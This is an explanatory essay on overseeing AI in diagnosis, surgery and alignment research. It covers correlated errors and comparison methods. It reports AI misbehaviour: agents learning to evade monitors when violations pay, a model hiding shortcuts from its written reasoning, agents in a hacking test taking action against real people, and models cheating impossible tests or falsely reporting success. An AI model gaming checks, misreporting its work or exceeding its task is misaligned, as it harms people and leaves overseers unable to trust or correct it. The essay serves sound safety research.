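Outcome monitoring works in surgery because surgeons make many of their mistakes independently and hospitals can learn from harm to some patients before it reaches everyone. AI weakens both conditions, because if one system replaces most surgeons, its errors occur in every hospital and few surgeons remain for comparison. Training can also teach a system to do well on its supervisors' measures without doing well for patients. But supervisors can record everything an AI system does, rerun its decisions and compare two versions on the same case. These advantages probably make a diagnostic AI easier to oversee than a radiologist, but help much less in AI safety research, where waiting for the outcome may be too dangerous.

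### One system in place of thousands of surgeons

Suppose 1,000 surgeons each perform 100 operations a year with a 3% death rate, and each has a 5% chance of having a bad habit that doubles the risk of death. About 50 surgeons will have the habit, and about 150 more patients will die each year. Now suppose one AI system performs all 100,000 operations and has the same 5% chance of having the habit. The expected number of extra deaths is still 150 a year, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 3,000.

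The 950 surgeons without the habit also show what normal results look like. A hospital that has only the system would have to compare its results with old records. That comparison would reveal a doubling of the death rate, but changes in patients or record-keeping could easily hide a 10% rise, which would mean 300 more deaths a year.

Surgeons can share errors too, as they did with keyhole surgery for cervical cancer. But about a quarter of patients were still having open surgery in 2018, so researchers could compare the two methods. The LACC trial, which randomly assigned patients to one or the other, would have been much harder to run if every hospital had switched to keyhole surgery and surgeons had lost the skill of operating openly.

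Hospitals could keep a basis for comparison by using AI systems from several developers. This would help only if the systems made different mistakes, and systems that learned from the same surgical videos might make the same ones. Human surgeons who keep operating would provide a more independent comparison, at least until new surgeons start learning their technique from the AI.

### When training works against the measure

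A surgeon can game a measure by recording patients as sicker than they are, but has to think of the trick and be willing to use it. Training an AI system strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so the system can learn to exploit a flaw in a measure without anyone having noticed the flaw or intended to exploit it.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) analyses the incentives of an AI agent that earns rewards for completing a task and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If a caught violation still earns the task reward, breaking the rule pays on average when:

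extra reward from breaking the rule > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent 10 extra points and the penalty for being caught is 50. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the expected penalty is 15 points, so the agent scores higher on average by obeying. But if the agent learns to evade the monitor until it catches only 10%, the expected penalty falls to 5 points and the agent scores higher by breaking the rule. More training can therefore make an agent less safe. A larger penalty would deter violations again, but it would also increase the reward for avoiding detection. The analysis shows that training can favour this behaviour, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

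Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a real example, in which a training run accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning, the text it generates before answering. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A supervisor who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

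In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the run was small and not part of any production model. With the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading the reasoning remained useful.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this kind of monitoring is promising but may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, now tracks the problem. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

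*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports, from tests of leading models before release, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. For a hospital, these changes would weaken the evidence from a system's visible reasoning, one of the few kinds available before any outcomes arrive.

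### Mistakes that reviewers do not expect

Experienced surgeons know where other surgeons tend to go wrong, but this knowledge may not help them oversee an AI system. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, AISI, 2026) calls errors that do not resemble human ones "alien mistakes". In its example, an AI agent writes a test for whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals, a behaviour called scheming, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test might detect from the name that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it.

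Unfamiliar mistakes can also make a sensible review policy fail. Suppose the hardest 10% of operations account for 60% of surgeons' mistakes. A hospital that reviews only those operations could catch up to 60% of the mistakes. If an AI system's mistakes are equally common in easy and hard operations, the same policy could catch at most 10%. Hospitals should therefore also review a random sample of operations, so they can at least estimate how often the system makes mistakes that reviewers can recognise.

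### Research that cannot wait for outcomes

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers hope AI agents will do a growing share of this work, with each generation helping to assess whether the next is safe. This work would lead to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

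Their main reason is that alignment researchers can't safely learn from outcomes. In most sciences, later work corrects earlier mistakes. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but they abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. Surgeons learned about keyhole surgery in a similar way, though with terrible harm to some patients. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers might release a dangerous AI system before anyone finds the mistake, and the harm might be irreversible.

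Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, measurements of a model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models. These are surrogates, like a scan after cancer surgery. But doctors can use the records of past patients to check whether scans predicted survival, and no such records exist for more capable AI systems.

Testing an AI system can harm people outside the test, whereas a surgical trial can harm only the people who enrol. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents, during a test of hacking ability, went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

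Smaller failures give alignment research some safe feedback, so the argument that it has none may be somewhat too strong. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. Such failures resemble the near misses on de Leval's chart, which would have given a warning before the run of deaths began. The argument's strength depends on whether a system capable of irreversible harm would first make smaller mistakes that people noticed, and a system that had learned to evade its monitors might not.

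Training on human approval could also leave mostly errors that reviewers can't see. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that models misbehave more on harder tasks. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Developers have since released newer models. People could detect these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they might not know whether an open research question can be answered.

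### Ten checks with one blind spot

A safety assessment can also reach the wrong conclusion even when every finding in it is correct. Suppose a system must pass ten checks, and each check misses a serious flaw 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss the flaw is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If the checks share one blind spot and all miss the same flaws, the other nine checks add nothing to the first, and the chance is still 30%.

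The table shows how this affects an assessment. It assumes that one in five of the systems tested has a serious flaw and that a sound system always passes. In the middle row, one flaw in ten is of a kind that no check can detect. Each check independently misses 22% of the remaining flaws, so each check's overall miss rate is still 30%.

| How the misses are related | Chance that all ten checks miss a flaw | Chance that a system is flawed after passing all ten |
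|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0006% | About 1 in 700,000 |
| A tenth of flaws in a shared blind spot | 10% | 2.4% |
| All misses in a shared blind spot | 30% | 7.0% |

Even the small shared blind spot makes a flaw more than 10,000 times as likely as it would be if the checks were independent. The designers stated each check's miss rate correctly, but multiplying the ten rates together is a mistake.

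Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading. Human researchers share assumptions too, but AI agents may also be trained on the same data or even be copies of one model. The agents can also produce far more papers, so an assessment may rest on many papers when nobody has worked out how they are connected. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how strongly AI agents' errors are correlated, so the size of the problem is unknown.

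Supervisors can plant flaws to test whether checks share blind spots. If they planted 100 flaws typical of real ones, ten independent checks would almost certainly catch every flaw between them, while ten checks with the same blind spot would all miss the same flaws, about 30 of them. But supervisors can plant only flaws they can think of.

The correlations can also change. Bowkis and colleagues note that if a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper based on the assumption that it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time. They add that existing scalable oversight methods, including debate, can't combine many uncertain and correlated findings well.

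### What is easier with software

A hospital can in principle record everything an AI system stores in memory during an operation. It can also log every image the system receives, every movement it makes and the exact software version. After a death, investigators wouldn't have to rely on a surgeon's recollection or on notes written afterwards. However, a log doesn't show whether a decision was right, and someone still has to find the important part of it.

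Investigators can also rerun the system on altered cases. If it chose a risky operation for a patient, they could change the patient's age, remove one blood test or use an image from a different scanner, and see which change alters the choice. A surgeon asked to reconsider the case would remember it and might know how it ended. But a rerun is a fair test only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* warns that agents that can distinguish between kinds of training may learn to follow safety rules in only some of them.

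Comparing versions on the same cases greatly reduces noise. Suppose one version reads 90% of scans correctly and another reads 91% correctly. If each version read different patients' scans, showing that the second was better would take about 13,500 scans per version for 80% power. If both read the same scans, and one was right and the other wrong on 3% of them, about 2,400 scans would be enough.

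The same idea can make surgical trials smaller. Suppose two versions of the system choose the same operation for 95% of patients. For the other 5%, the new version's choice raises the risk of death from 3% to 9%, so the overall death rate rises from 3.0% to 3.3%. A trial that randomised all patients would need about 53,000 on each version. But a hospital could run both versions on each patient's records before surgery and randomise only the patients on whom they disagreed. It would then need about 240 patients per version, and would have to screen about 9,700 referrals to find them.

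This works only for decisions made before the operation. Once two versions would cut in different places, a recording of one operation doesn't show what the other version would have seen. The smaller trial also doesn't shorten the wait for late outcomes.

Developers can withdraw a faulty version of an AI system everywhere within a day, whereas the ASR hip was not withdrawn worldwide until three years after the Australian registry reported on it. But a faulty update can spread just as fast, so this speed improves safety only if developers release new versions gradually.

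### Diagnosis, surgery and alignment research

The table compares the three settings on the points that matter most to a supervisor.

| | Diagnosis | Surgery | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can supervisors learn whether a decision was right? | Often, from a biopsy or later illness | Usually only on average, sometimes after years | Perhaps not before release |
| What can they rerun? | The whole decision | The plan, but not the operation | Experiments and analyses |
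| What can they compare it with? | Another reading of the same scan | Similar patients who had different care | Other researchers, who may share its assumptions |
| What can they reverse? | Some missed diagnoses, if found early | The software, but not the operation | Some flawed work, if found before release |

Diagnosis has the best balance of advantages and drawbacks. An AI system that reads scans may make the same mistake in every hospital, but a hospital can cheaply have a radiologist or a different system read a random sample of the same scans. The main weakness is that patients whom the system wrongly clears may not have a biopsy, so hospitals would have to follow the patients it clears, as the MASAI trial did when it counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. With that follow-up, an AI system should be easier to oversee than radiologists, whose individual results are much noisier.

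An AI system should be easier to oversee than a surgeon if the harm it causes appears early, but harm that appears late could reach far more patients. Regulators can reduce this danger by limiting the share of patients that any one system treats until it has a long record.

Alignment research has the worst balance of advantages and disadvantages for oversight. Developers can log and rerun the agents' work, but they may have no correct answer to compare it with. Withdrawing a faulty agent may not undo its influence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that flaws in AI research can carry over into the models that developers train with it. These flaws are expensive to fix, because developers must retrain the model, and may be impossible to detect.

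Reviewers may run out of time long before the work becomes too advanced for them. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose that independent auditors select important pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If those people can't, development that depends on the work would stop until they can. This is a sensible way to prevent careless approval, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that the researchers and auditors all shared, and it would be harder to apply to work that no person could understand.

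Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on research that people have completed too recently for it to be in the agents' training data. The agents would receive the notes, code and documents from partway through a project and try to continue it, and researchers would compare their results with the human team's. This would provide something like an outcome without releasing a dangerous system. However, it can test agents only on questions that people have managed to answer, which may not include the most important questions about a more capable system.
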